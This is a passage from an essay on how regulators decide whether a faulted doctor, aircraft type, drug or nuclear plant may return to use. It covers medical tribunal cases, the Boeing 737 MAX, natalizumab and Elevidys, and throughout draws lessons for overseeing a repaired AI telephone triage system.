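To judge the chance of repetition, tribunals look at the doctor's insight, which means whether the doctor understands and accepts what went wrong. Cohen had admitted most of the facts, and Silber thought Cohen had learned a lesson from the suspension and conditions. More than twenty surgeons and anaesthetists had written in Cohen's support. Silber found their letters reassuring but did not base his decision on them, because an earlier case raised doubt about whether a panel could consider a doctor's general record at the impairment stage.

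He was probably right to rely on other evidence, because doctors choose their own referees. Silber also thought that patients would have complained if Cohen had made similar errors before, but few patients know whether their anaesthetist keeps good notes.

Most of this also applies to AI. A board could ask for months of monitored calls after a repair, and it should give them more weight than the developer's account of its new procedures. But the lesson Cohen learned has no direct equivalent, because a hearing may make a developer more careful but doesn't affect the model unless somebody changes it.

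### Grant: unfit without being dangerous

Paula Grant was a senior midwife in Essex. In 2006 a junior midwife asked her to examine a woman in labour, and she failed to do so. When the junior reported this, Grant bullied her for almost a year and once locked her in a room to question her. Grant also spoke harshly to a woman whose baby had died in the womb. When another woman gave birth at 20 weeks, Grant did not check the baby for a heartbeat, although the junior and the parents saw it moving. She later altered the funeral form so that the time of death matched the time of birth.

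A committee of the Nursing and Midwifery Council found misconduct but no impairment. It worked through the three questions from *Cohen* and accepted that Grant had changed. She had done well in supervised practice, taken several courses and paid for a year-long counselling diploma herself. The way she gave evidence had also changed profoundly between the two parts of the hearing. The committee thought it "most unlikely" that she would commit misconduct again.

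The Council for Healthcare Regulatory Excellence, which oversaw the health regulators, appealed. Cox held that the committee had mistaken a list of relevant factors for a complete test. The committee should also have asked whether failing to find impairment would undermine professional standards and public confidence. So a practitioner's fitness to practise may be impaired even if they pose no further risk to patients.

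Grant was not a clear example of such a practitioner. She had been suspended for most of the period, so she could offer mainly courses, whereas Cohen had offered monitored work. Courses had not obviously helped her before. During her supervised practice, a training manager was surprised to find her rude, because he knew she had already attended communication training. In April 2010 she still told the committee that she had never been unsafe. Cox found the committee's decision manifestly inappropriate as well as wrongly reasoned.

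The case for a separate public-confidence ground starts with patients, who have to trust strangers with their lives and can rarely judge their competence. If a midwife can bully a colleague and alter records, then avoid any formal consequence by reforming before the hearing, patients and colleagues have reason to doubt that the profession takes its rules seriously. Grant's regulator could not issue a warning, so a finding of no impairment amounted to a complete acquittal. Lord Bingham had gone further in *Bolton v Law Society* (1994), a solicitor's case, holding that the reputation of the profession matters more than the fortunes of any one member.

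Critics can fairly call it punishment to suspend a doctor who is no more dangerous than her colleagues, although tribunals insist that sanctions protect the public and do not punish. Her suspension makes patients no safer, and its length depends largely on how bad her past conduct was, much like the length of a prison sentence. In *Bijl v GMC* (2001), Lord Hoffmann warned against sacrificing the career of a competent, harmless doctor "to satisfy a demand for blame and punishment".

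The courts define public confidence as the confidence of an informed and reasonable person who understands how serious the sanction is. This protects doctors from decisions driven by angry headlines, but it also means that nobody measures public confidence and the tribunal has to imagine what such a person would think. Relying on public confidence is easier to defend when it leads only to a finding of impairment, which records the wrongdoing, than when it stops a capable doctor from practising for years.

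The objection is even stronger for an AI system. If a board kept a repaired night telephone line switched off only to show how seriously it took the injury, callers would lose the service because of a rebuke meant for the developer. A fine or a published finding of fault would penalise the developer directly.

### Coming back after erasure

A doctor who is struck off stays off the register for at least five years. A doctor who then applies for restoration must satisfy a tribunal that they are fit to practise. The GMC had to prove its allegations at the original hearing, but at the restoration hearing the doctor loses if the evidence of change is too weak.

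The leading case concerns Shekhar Chandra, who was struck off in 2008 for sexual misconduct towards a patient. According to 2 Hare Court's *GMC v Chandra [2018] EWCA Civ 1898* (2018), he lied at his hearing and again in an unsuccessful appeal, and admitted the misconduct only when he applied to return. A tribunal restored him to the register. The GMC appealed to the High Court, arguing that a doctor struck off for serious misconduct should be restored only in exceptional circumstances (2 Hare Court, *The Proper Approach to Restoration Hearings*, 2017).

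That rule applies to solicitors, but the Court of Appeal did not adopt it for doctors. *People can and do change (Part 3)?* (Chun, 2018) quotes a case summary that gives the test as the one used at the sanction stage: whether the applicant is fit to practise, having regard to all three parts of public protection. The court also refused to weaken the *Bolton* principle, so public confidence matters as much at restoration as at erasure.

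A tribunal could therefore accept that a reformed doctor is safe and still refuse the application, because five years of study and honest reflection can reduce the risk of repetition but cannot make the original act less serious. It could refuse the next application for the same reason.

Chandra's late admission is also hard to interpret. It is evidence of insight, but it confirms that he lied before. Anyone who wants to return also has a strong motive to admit fault, including a doctor whom a tribunal wrongly found guilty, who may have to choose between a false confession and permanent exclusion. A board should be equally careful with a developer that denies a fault for months and then concedes it in its application to restart. The concession matters less than whether the developer can now demonstrate the fault and show that the repair removes it.

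### Bawa-Garba: one death, several causes

On 18 February 2011, Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy with Down's syndrome and a history of heart surgery, arrived limp and unresponsive at Leicester Royal Infirmary. Hadiza Bawa-Garba was the most senior junior doctor on duty in the children's assessment unit. She treated him for gastroenteritis and dehydration, but he had pneumonia that had led to septic shock, and he died that evening.

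Bawa-Garba made serious mistakes. An X-ray taken at about noon would have shown the pneumonia, but she did not look at it until three o'clock. She did not act properly on blood results that pointed to infection and organ failure, and she did not raise concerns with the consultant.

Other things had gone wrong too. She had recently come back from 14 months of maternity leave, and this was her first shift in an acute setting since her return. She was covering the emergency department and a ward as well as the assessment unit, and worked 12 or 13 hours without a break. A computer failure delayed the blood results. The unit was short of permanent nurses, and she said at her trial that a nurse had failed to tell her Jack was getting worse.

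In 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter. The judge had told them that they could convict only if her conduct was "truly exceptionally bad". She received a suspended prison sentence.

When the medical tribunal considered her case in 2017, she had worked safely at the same hospital for almost four years after Jack's death. A consultant had supervised her, at first meeting her every two weeks, and two consultants called her excellent. The tribunal concluded that she had remedied her failings and that the risk of another sudden lapse was "no higher than for any other reasonably competent doctor". But it still found her fitness to practise impaired, solely to maintain public confidence and professional standards. She is a much clearer example than Grant of a safe practitioner whom a tribunal found unfit.

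The tribunal suspended her for 12 months. The GMC wanted erasure and appealed because it believed the tribunal had "wrongly revisited the findings of the criminal court". Two High Court judges agreed. They considered her failings exceptionally bad despite the hospital's, and thought only erasure would maintain public confidence.

In August 2018 the Court of Appeal restored the suspension. It held that the tribunal could consider the hospital's failings without contradicting the jury. The jury had to decide whether Bawa-Garba was guilty, and the trial judge had told them to set aside any feelings about the hospital's part in the death. The prosecution and defence had also agreed not to show them the hospital's own investigation report. The tribunal, by contrast, had to choose the sanction that would best protect the public in future. The court added that some manslaughters by gross negligence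 are more blameworthy than others. The sentencing judge had taken the circumstances into account, and the tribunal could do the same.

The Court of Appeal also found that the High Court had in effect presumed erasure whenever a doctor's incompetence causes serious harm, unless there are strong enough reasons against it. No such presumption exists. The Court of Appeal held that an expert tribunal could properly choose suspension, though it regarded the choice as one on which reasonable people may disagree. One factor in her favour was the useful work a competent doctor could still do for patients.

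The tribunal had ordered a review, to be held before the suspension ended, partly because Bawa-Garba had not given evidence and it could not be sure that her insight was complete. The Court of Appeal sent the case back for that review.

The hospital's failings counted as mitigation, which weakened the case for striking her off. They also affect whether a similar death could happen again. If a tired doctor, missing staff and a broken computer system together caused a death, returning the doctor to an unchanged hospital leaves much of the danger in place. The tribunal had power only over the doctor. Her four safe years at the same hospital were some reassurance that she could work safely there, but they could not show that the next overstretched doctor would do better.

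The board responsible for the night telephone line would have to consider both effects. Suppose the system missed the sepsis partly because the hospital group had removed the nurse who used to check long calls. That would be a reason to blame the developer less, but not to switch the system back on before the nurse, or an equally good check, was in place.

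## The Boeing 737 MAX: clearing an aircraft type to fly after two crashes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft type is safe enough to fly in the United States. It made that decision twice about the Boeing 737 MAX, each time after a fatal crash. In November 2018 it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. Two years later, after a second crash and twenty months on the ground, it cleared the aircraft to fly again. Both times, the legal question was only whether the aircraft was unsafe. There was no separate stage for considering people's interests, like the welfare stage in a family court.

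### One faulty sensor

The MAX had flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became unusually high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the original MCAS used only one at a time, and it could push the nose down repeatedly.

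On 29 October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 reported a falsely high angle of attack. The MCAS software activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in very similar circumstances, killing 157. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, lists Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react and weak oversight by the FAA among the causes. In 2016 the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the flight manual, so most MAX pilots did not know the software existed.

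### Still flying after the first crash

On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive warning airlines that a false sensor reading could cause a steep loss of height and "possible impact with terrain" (House Transportation Committee background paper, 2019). The directive told pilots to use an existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. This was in effect a decision to return the aircraft to use, because the FAA was setting the terms on which the MAX would go on carrying passengers after a MAX crash had killed 189 people.

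Those terms depended on pilots recognising the fault, but the directive did not mention MCAS. FAA staff had named it in a draft and then deleted the reference. Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, explained that the name might have confused pilots in an emergency because it was not in their manuals. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive listed too many possible symptoms, and that an MCAS failure did not look to pilots like the ordinary fault they had trained for. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, under pressure from them.

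On 3 December the FAA completed a risk analysis that projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing never fixed MCAS, even with the emergency directive in force. The analysis assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft and that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that a correct response meant one within 10 seconds. The House report puts the fleet's life at 30 years and the projected deaths at over 2,900, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes over lifetime* (2019) gives about 45 years and 15.4 crashes.

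The FAA thought it was accepting a smaller risk than the projection suggests, because it expected a repair by July 2019. The projected 15.4 crashes across 4,800 aircraft over 30 years come to about one per 9,400 aircraft-years. Roughly 350 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would accumulate about 200 aircraft-years. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of another crash before the repair was about 2%.

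But this figure depends on the assumption about pilots. If one crew in ten failed to respond in time, the chance would be close to 20%. If half failed, the FAA should have expected about one more crash before July.

There was already some reason to doubt the assumption. MCAS had also activated by mistake on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash, and that crew had recovered. At a U.S. House hearing in December 2019, committee chair Peter DeFazio pointed out that this was a success rate of 50%. Two flights are far too few to establish a rate, and the FAA would not have run the analysis without a crash, so the sample was bound to include a failure. Still, if only one crew in 100 would fail, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts is about 2%.

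Boeing had better evidence from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to the fault and called the result catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to recognise and react to such a fault in about four seconds. The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

It is also unclear who used the analysis. A review board in the FAA's Seattle office considered it on 11 December, but the FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had known of it. Ali Bahrami, the head of aviation safety, said he was not familiar with the details. In February 2019 he and other FAA officials told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". He later confirmed that the FAA had decided the software changes could wait, and defended relying on pilots, saying they are "part of the system".

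Dickson's explanations were hard to reconcile. He told the hearing that in December 2018 the FAA did not really know the root cause of the crash. But in written answers he said the agency had already decided that MCAS needed a design change by the time it issued the emergency directive. According to Aerospace America, he also defended not grounding the fleet by saying the FAA had thought the directive was enough.

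The Department of Transportation's Inspector General later found that the FAA had followed its procedures for assessing risk after an accident, as HSToday reported. This is limited evidence that the decision was sound, because the same review found weaknesses in those procedures. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* lists two of them: guidance about a decade old, and too little measured data on human behavior, on which the 2% depended.

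Even with a reliable estimate of 2%, someone still had to decide whether avoiding a seven-month grounding was worth a one-in-fifty chance of another crash. That was a judgement about whose interests should count, and the people who would have died could not make it, because neither passengers nor pilots knew the odds. The aircraft was also flying by default, so nobody had to prove that pilots could cope with the fault. Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387 by the time of the second crash.

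A hospital group could make the same mistake with the night telephone line if it left the system running and told nurses to look out for odd advice, but didn't tell them that the system loses symptoms mentioned early in long calls. It would be relying on the nurses to catch a fault it had not described.

### What Boeing had to fix

After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. According to AVweb's summary of the Inspector General's review, the United States waited because it wanted more detailed data, and FAA leaders had not overruled internal recommendations. The American grounding shifted the burden of proof from anyone who wanted the aircraft grounded to Boeing, which now had to make the case for flying it.

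Under US regulations, the FAA must issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to owners and operators, when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and that condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. For the MAX, the FAA (2020) published a proposed directive on 6 August 2020, invited public comments, and issued the final version on 18 November. Operators had to complete the required changes before flying the aircraft again.

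The FAA's final directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), defined the unsafe condition narrowly. One falsely high sensor reading could push the nose down repeatedly and, together with other effects in the cockpit, leave the crew unable to fly and land safely. Boeing therefore had a specific fault to remove, and others could check whether it had done so.

The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can no longer move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the control column alone. The flight computers also check each other's commands. Before each aircraft carried passengers again, its operator had to separate some wiring, install an alert that warns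 pilots when the sensors disagree, test the sensors and make a readiness flight. Boeing had intended the alert to be standard on the original MAX, but had mistakenly made it work only on aircraft with an optional display.

Boeing had to show that the aircraft could continue to fly and land safely after any single failure or combination of failures, except combinations it had shown to be extremely improbable. This exception can let a dangerous combination through if the manufacturer underestimates its probability. In its review after the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the FAA that it had never simulated the loss of one sensor followed by a false reading from the other, because it considered the combination extremely improbable. In 2020 the FAA still considered it extremely improbable, but its engineers and pilots tested it anyway and found that pilots could control the aircraft. A board should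 likewise ask an AI developer to test any disastrous failure that is easy to simulate, even if the developer estimates that it will almost never happen.

A Technical Advisory Board also reviewed the redesign. Its experts came from NASA, the US Air Force, the Volpe transport research centre and parts of the FAA that had not worked on the original approval. Matthew Kiefer, a member, told the December 2019 hearing that nobody had pressed the board to reach a particular conclusion or meet a deadline. The board identified the problems that Boeing had to resolve before the aircraft could return to service, and the FAA reported that Boeing had resolved all of them to the members' satisfaction.

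In September 2020 regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU had airline pilots from each jurisdiction, with varied experience, try the new procedures and training. This let the FAA observe how some crews handled the fault, which in 2018 it had assumed 99% of crews would cope with. The regulators concluded that every airline pilot needed special training to fly the MAX, including time in a full flight simulator. Boeing had designed the aircraft to spare airlines much of the cost of such training. The FAA also simplified a checklist after the evaluation.

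After clearing the design, the FAA still had to approve each US airline's training programme before that airline's MAXs could return to service. It also kept for itself the task of certifying each MAX built since the grounding.

### The families' objections

The FAA received about 230 submissions on the proposed directive, including one from the families of those who died on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Several commenters wanted MCAS removed. The families had fundamental concerns about its design and about whether it would still be available after a failure. They, the British Airline Pilots' Association and others also asked for at least a third source of angle-of-attack data. When two sensors disagree, the software cannot determine which is wrong, so it has to turn MCAS off. A third sensor would let it ignore the reading that doesn't match the other two and keep MCAS running.

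The FAA replied that the MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS. This is consistent with Boeing having added MCAS to make the aircraft's handling meet FAA rules, because the rules require less of an aircraft after a failure than of one in full working order. A twin-engine aircraft, for example, needs both engines to meet every requirement but must be able to land with one. The FAA's answer is good as long as the aircraft is safe with MCAS off, which the FAA said it had confirmed by analysis, simulation and test flights.

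The families also asked for better alerts about MCAS, and some commenters wanted a signal whenever it activated normally. The FAA answered that pilots can already see and hear the trim wheels turn beside them, and that another alert could distract them at a difficult moment. It had given a similar reason for leaving MCAS out of the 2018 directive. The argument was stronger in 2020, because pilots would learn about the system in training and a warning light would come on if it failed.

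So the families had a real chance to challenge the engineering, and the FAA gave reasons for rejecting their requests. It did not consider whether returning the aircraft to service was right for the families or for future passengers. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, his three children and his mother-in-law on the Ethiopian flight, told Congress he had nightmares about his children's last moments. Under the unsafe-condition test, the decision depended only on whether the aircraft was safe, regardless of such losses or of demand from airlines.

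That restraint protects the finding from pressure on both sides. A medical tribunal can suspend a doctor who is no longer dangerous to maintain public confidence, but the unsafe-condition test does not let the FAA keep an aircraft grounded for that reason. Passengers' interests are considered earlier, in the regulations that set how rare a disaster must be. This works tolerably well for airliners, because almost everyone on board wants the same thing and faces much the same risk. It would work less well for the night telephone line, where the callers who benefit are mostly not the ones in danger.

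### Europe and China decide for themselves

The FAA's decision did not bind other countries. But the agency said in its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) that it would restrict foreign MAX aircraft entering US airspace unless their home regulator required the same changes or something at least as safe.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) cleared the MAX on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. After its own review, it required largely the same repairs and training, but added conditions. EASA allowed crews to disconnect a stick shaker, the device that warns of a stall by shaking the control column, if a false reading set it off and it distracted them. It also temporarily barred the MAX from certain high-precision landing approaches. Boeing committed to EASA that it would make the aircraft more resistant to sensor failures in the longer term, which partly met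 what the families had asked for.

China's regulator waited until 2 December 2021 to issue its own directive, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. The regulator had said it wanted approved design changes, adequate pilot training and clear conclusions from the investigations of both crashes. The last condition concerns whether to restart before the cause is understood, a question that came up again at OpenAI in 2026. China's delay coincided with a trade dispute with the United States, so it is hard to read as a purely technical decision.

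The three regulators cleared the MAX in the reverse of the order in which they had grounded it, with the FAA first and China's regulator last. Because they decided separately, passengers in Europe and China were protected a day or two earlier in March 2019. In 2020 and 2021, the main effect was that Boeing had to convince more than one regulator. The FAA had approved the original aircraft and had an interest in showing that its system worked, so a second opinion was more valuable than usual. That opinion was not fully independent, because the American and European regulators were studying the same redesign and much of the same evidence from Boeing. Similarly, if several countries' regulators all rely on one developer's tests of a repaired AI system, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

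### The door plug in 2024

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the aircraft, a 737 MAX 9, about two months earlier, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024). Nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of the same model within hours.

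Less than three weeks later the FAA approved an inspection and maintenance process, and each aircraft could return to service once it passed. The FAA did this before accident investigators published their preliminary findings in February, which reported that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place had been missing. Clearing aircraft this early was more defensible than leaving the fleet flying in 2018, when the fault was in every aircraft's software and the safeguard was a guess about how pilots would respond. A mechanic can open a door plug and see whether it is properly secured, but few AI faults are that easy to inspect.

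The FAA dealt separately with the factory that had sent out an aircraft without its bolts, since inspecting 171 aircraft did nothing to correct the factory's failings. On the day it approved the inspections, it told Boeing that it would not allow any increase in MAX production. Airlines and their passengers could use the inspected aircraft again while Boeing remained under a restriction aimed at its own failings. The FAA held Boeing to 38 aircraft a month until October 2025, when it raised the limit to 42.

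## Natalizumab: returning a drug to patients who wanted it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs a drug's benefits against its harms when deciding whether a company may sell it. The FDA can therefore let a drug return to the market even if it expects the drug to kill some patients. It did this in June 2006 with natalizumab (brand name Tysabri), a drug for multiple sclerosis.

In multiple sclerosis (MS), the immune system attacks the protective coating of nerves in the brain and spinal cord. Most patients have relapses, in which symptoms flare up and then subside to varying degrees, and many later become steadily more disabled. Natalizumab, given by infusion every four weeks, probably works by keeping inflammatory white blood cells out of the brain. FDA's *Natalizumab (Tysabri) for Multiple Sclerosis* (2006), a briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers, reports that the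 agency approved the drug on 23 November 2004, based on one year of results from two trials that still had a year to run. The agency accepted early results because natalizumab seemed to reduce relapses about twice as much as the standard drugs did.

In February 2005 the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, reported that two MS patients in trials of the drug had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. Many people carry the virus that causes PML without falling ill, because a healthy immune system suppresses it. Biogen withdrew the drug on 28 February, after about 7,000 patients had received it outside the trials. A review of past trial patients then found a third case, in a man with the bowel disorder Crohn's disease, whose doctors had mistaken the infection for a brain tumour. He and one of the MS patients died.

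### Three cases in about 3,000 patients

Biogen spent the next few months looking for more cases of PML. Of 2,248 eligible people from its main MS trials, 2,046 took part. Nearly all had a neurological examination and a brain scan, and 329 gave spinal fluid for virus tests. This search and a parallel study of people with Crohn's disease or rheumatoid arthritis covered about 3,000 patients who had taken natalizumab. Three outside experts reviewed the suspicious cases, and Biogen's representatives had no vote. The experts found no new cases, but they could not rule out PML in one patient because test results were missing.

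Tarek Yousry, one of the three experts, and his colleagues published the results in March 2006. They estimated the risk at 1 case per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.8. Among 100,000 patients, that would mean about 100 cases, but plausibly as few as 20 or as many as 280. The patients had taken natalizumab for an average of about 18 months, so nobody knew the risk of longer treatment. The search had also missed nearly 90 treated MS patients, and one undetected case among them would have raised the estimate by a third.

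The recurrence finding was therefore that the harm would happen again, at a rate researchers could roughly estimate. Boeing had rewritten the faulty software before the 737 MAX returned, but Biogen had no repair to offer, and the drug was the same in 2006 as in 2005.

All three patients had taken other drugs that act on the immune system, so natalizumab might have been dangerous only in combination, which would have made the forecast much more favourable. The FDA asked its advisers whether they believed this, but its own staff thought the data could not settle the question. The agency barred combined treatment as a precaution and still warned that natalizumab might cause PML on its own. An AI developer with a plausible but unproved explanation for a failure could likewise guard against the suspected cause without claiming that the risk has gone.

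### What patients stood to gain

Both trials had finished by 2006. In the main one, patients on natalizumab averaged 0.25 relapses a year, about two thirds fewer than the 0.76 for patients on a placebo. After two years, disability had worsened in 17% of the natalizumab group and 29% of the placebo group. The evidence for the benefit was much stronger than the evidence about the size of the risk.

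On these figures, giving natalizumab rather than a placebo to 1,000 patients for two years would prevent about 1,000 relapses and keep disability from worsening in about 120 people. It would also cause perhaps one case of PML, or about three at the top of the estimated range. Comparing natalizumab with a placebo overstates its benefit over existing treatment, because the standard drugs already prevented about 30% of relapses, though they did not help everyone and many patients could not tolerate them. The figures also cannot determine how many relapses are worth one death. FDA staff pointed out that many people with MS have a fairly mild illness, and that for them any risk of PML might be too much.

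The FDA's advisory committee met on 7 and 8 March 2006. The agency had added the second day because so many patients asked to testify (Pink Sheet, 2006). BioWorld reported three hours of public testimony before a crowd that extended into the hallways. Nearly every patient described getting better on natalizumab and asked to take it again. Pamela Clark, who had paid her own way from Salt Lake City, said that patients knew the risks of experimental drugs but "also understand the risks of doing nothing".

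The testimony was good evidence of what these patients valued but weaker evidence of how well the drug worked, because the people it had helped had the most reason to travel to testify. Wray, in *PR View*, counted more than 40 patients, most of them in favour of the drug's return, and reported that the family of Anita Smith, who had died of PML, opposed it. Greg Shoukimas, a doctor who had treated Smith, told the committee that her MS diagnosis "was never clearly established" and that her enrolment in the trial was "incomprehensible". If he was right, she may have taken the risk without having the disease that could have justified it.

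### The vote and the conditions

The FDA first asked the committee whether natalizumab worked, what other dangers it posed and whether the risk of PML was confined to combined treatment. It then asked whether to wait for more data and which patients might reasonably take the drug. It asked for a vote on returning natalizumab to the market only after those questions, and then asked the committee to discuss conditions for its return. This order was sensible because members could disagree about who should take the drug without reopening the question of how dangerous it was.

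The committee voted 12–0 for natalizumab's return, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Backs Biogen Drug* (2006). Its chairman, Karl Kieburtz, expected more cases and said it was "likely we are going to see deaths", but thought doctors and patients could strike a reasonable balance with some restrictions. The committee voted 7–5 against requiring patients to try a safer drug first, leaving that decision to them and their doctors.

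The FDA was a little stricter. Katz, of the agency's neurology division, quotes the label as saying that natalizumab was "generally recommended" for patients who had responded poorly to another MS treatment or could not tolerate one. Doctors kept some discretion.

Biogen had first proposed a voluntary safety programme, but the FDA insisted on a compulsory one. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, published on the day of the return, 5 June 2006, sets out the terms. Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle the drug, and only for patients enrolled in the programme. Each patient needed a brain scan before starting, to help doctors later tell PML from worsening MS. Doctors then had to check the patient after three months, after six months and every six months after that, and report the results to Biogen.

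These checks could do little to prevent PML. Nobody could predict who would get it, no treatment existed, and FDA staff did not know whether regular scans or virus tests would help. The programme was better suited to measuring the risk. The FDA had given a similar reason for letting a clinical trial restart in February 2006, saying that the trial, with as much monitoring as feasible, could begin to show how large the risk was.

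The companies ran the programme themselves and sent the FDA periodic reports. They could also earn more than $2 billion a year from the drug, which cost an estimated $23,500 per patient annually and which they thought might interest 100,000 Americans. An independent body would have been a better choice to keep the register.

### Why patients could accept the risk

MS patients in 2006 could learn the risk of PML, as far as anyone knew it, and could refuse natalizumab or stop the infusions later. PML would injure only the patient, who would also be the one to have fewer relapses. By contrast, when the FAA left the 737 MAX flying in late 2018, passengers did not know that the agency was relying on pilots to recover from a known fault.

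The FDA therefore did not have to decide for every patient how many prevented relapses would justify one death from the drug. Two people with the same illness could reasonably make different choices, and each would bear the consequences of their own, whereas a pedestrian near a driverless car has not chosen to accept its risks.

Patients' consent alone would not have been enough to justify returning natalizumab. The first trial patients had consented, but nobody could have warned them about PML. People with a disabling disease and few alternatives may accept almost anything that offers hope, so someone has to check that the hope is justified. The FDA first established that natalizumab worked, then ruled out the drug combinations it considered too risky, and let patients choose within those limits.

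The hospital group could do something similar on its night telephone line by telling callers about the earlier failure and letting them wait for a nurse instead. That would work well for a caller with a sore throat. But a caller with sepsis may be confused, and she is unlikely to know that the system misses cases like hers. Her choice would be worth much less than that of an MS patient who had discussed the drug with a neurologist.

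### What doctors learned after the return

Bloomgren and colleagues, in *Risk of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (2012), counted 212 confirmed cases among 99,571 patients by the end of February 2012. This was 2.1 per 1,000, about twice the 2006 estimate but within its confidence interval. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports 566 cases by June 2015 and an estimated risk of almost 4 per 1,000, which is above that interval. The 2006 estimate may still have been right for 18 months of treatment, but the risk grew the longer patients stayed on the drug.

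The average also covered patients with very different risks. Robert Fox, a neurologist at the Cleveland Clinic who had no part in the study by Bloomgren and colleagues, told Practical Neurology (2012) that natalizumab was "a different drug for different patients". The study grouped patients by three risk factors: antibodies to the virus, earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system, and more than two years on natalizumab. The estimated risk was at most 0.09 per 1,000 among patients without antibodies and 11.1 per 1,000, more than a hundred times higher, among those with all three risk factors.

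So the patients of 2006 had accepted an average risk that applied to few of them. Someone willing to accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 might well refuse one of 1 in 90, and a patient without antibodies might have turned down a drug that was fairly safe for her. Their consent was as well informed as it could be at the time, but later patients could make a much better decision.

Later figures also supported the FDA's decision not to base its forecast on the theory that natalizumab was dangerous only alongside other immune drugs. *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* puts the six-year risk for patients with antibodies at 2.7% if they had previously taken immunosuppressants, and still at 1.7% if they had not.

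Three cases were too few to reveal these groups. Doctors learned about them because they kept looking for PML after the drug returned to use, knew roughly how many people had taken it, and had blood samples from before some patients fell ill. By then, 212 patients had developed PML. Doctors had earlier samples from only 54 of them, but all 54 had antibodies.

Returning a product to use under surveillance is therefore partly an experiment on its users, and it is easier to defend if it is designed to find out which of them are in danger. For the night telephone line, the hospital group would need to keep full records of calls and find out what happened to callers afterwards, including those advised to stay at home, some of whom might end up in a different hospital. If the group counted only complaints, it could report a reassuring average and never discover that most of the danger was in long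 calls.

### Elevidys: a return for one group of patients

Doctors could identify a higher-risk group much sooner with Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. A boy died of liver failure after treatment in March 2025, and a second patient died in June, also after liver damage, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment*. A third patient, who had received an experimental gene therapy for a different muscle disease, died later, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs*. In July the manufacturer, Sarepta, halted all US shipments of Elevidys, then resumed them within days for patients who could still walk. Patients who could not walk, about half of all people with Duchenne, remained without it.

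In November 2025 the FDA added its strongest warning to the therapy's label and limited approval to patients aged four and over who can walk. The evidence of benefit was also better for these patients, because Sarepta's main trial had tested the therapy in them. The company reported in January 2026 that, over the three years after treatment, they had declined at least 70% more slowly on two timed movement tests than an outside comparison group. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with a placebo group, but there was even less evidence of benefit for patients who cannot walk, and their risk was apparently greater.

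Consent also gives less protection with Elevidys. Many of the patients are children whose parents decide for them, and nobody can reverse a gene therapy after the first sign of liver damage, whereas an MS patient can stop taking natalizumab. These are good reasons to be stricter with Elevidys, although patients who cannot walk have a more advanced disease and may permanently lose abilities while they wait.

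The night telephone line could likewise return for short calls only. Nurses would take the long calls while the hospital group kept testing the repair.

Elevidys was still on sale in August 2026, when Sarepta (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $98.1 million from it. The company hopes to make it available again to patients who cannot walk. It is testing whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, can protect the liver in about 25 of them, and expects 12-week results in early 2027. A trial this small can miss a serious danger. If the true risk of liver failure were 5%, more than a quarter of such trials would have no cases.

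## Nuclear restarts: the regulator's safety finding and the residents' consent

A person who lives near a nuclear plant can refuse its risks only by moving away, whereas an MS patient can simply decline natalizumab. If the residents' consent is to count, somebody has to give or withhold it for the whole area. In 1982, voters in three counties around Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania opposed a restart, but the regulator allowed it in 1985 because its authority covered only safety. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan, reactors that had passed their safety review stayed off until the local governor and assembly agreed to a restart in 2025.

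The companies that owned the idle reactors at both plants were responsible for accidents in other reactors, not in these, so the main doubt was whether the companies were fit to run any nuclear plant.

### Three Mile Island: what the operator had to show

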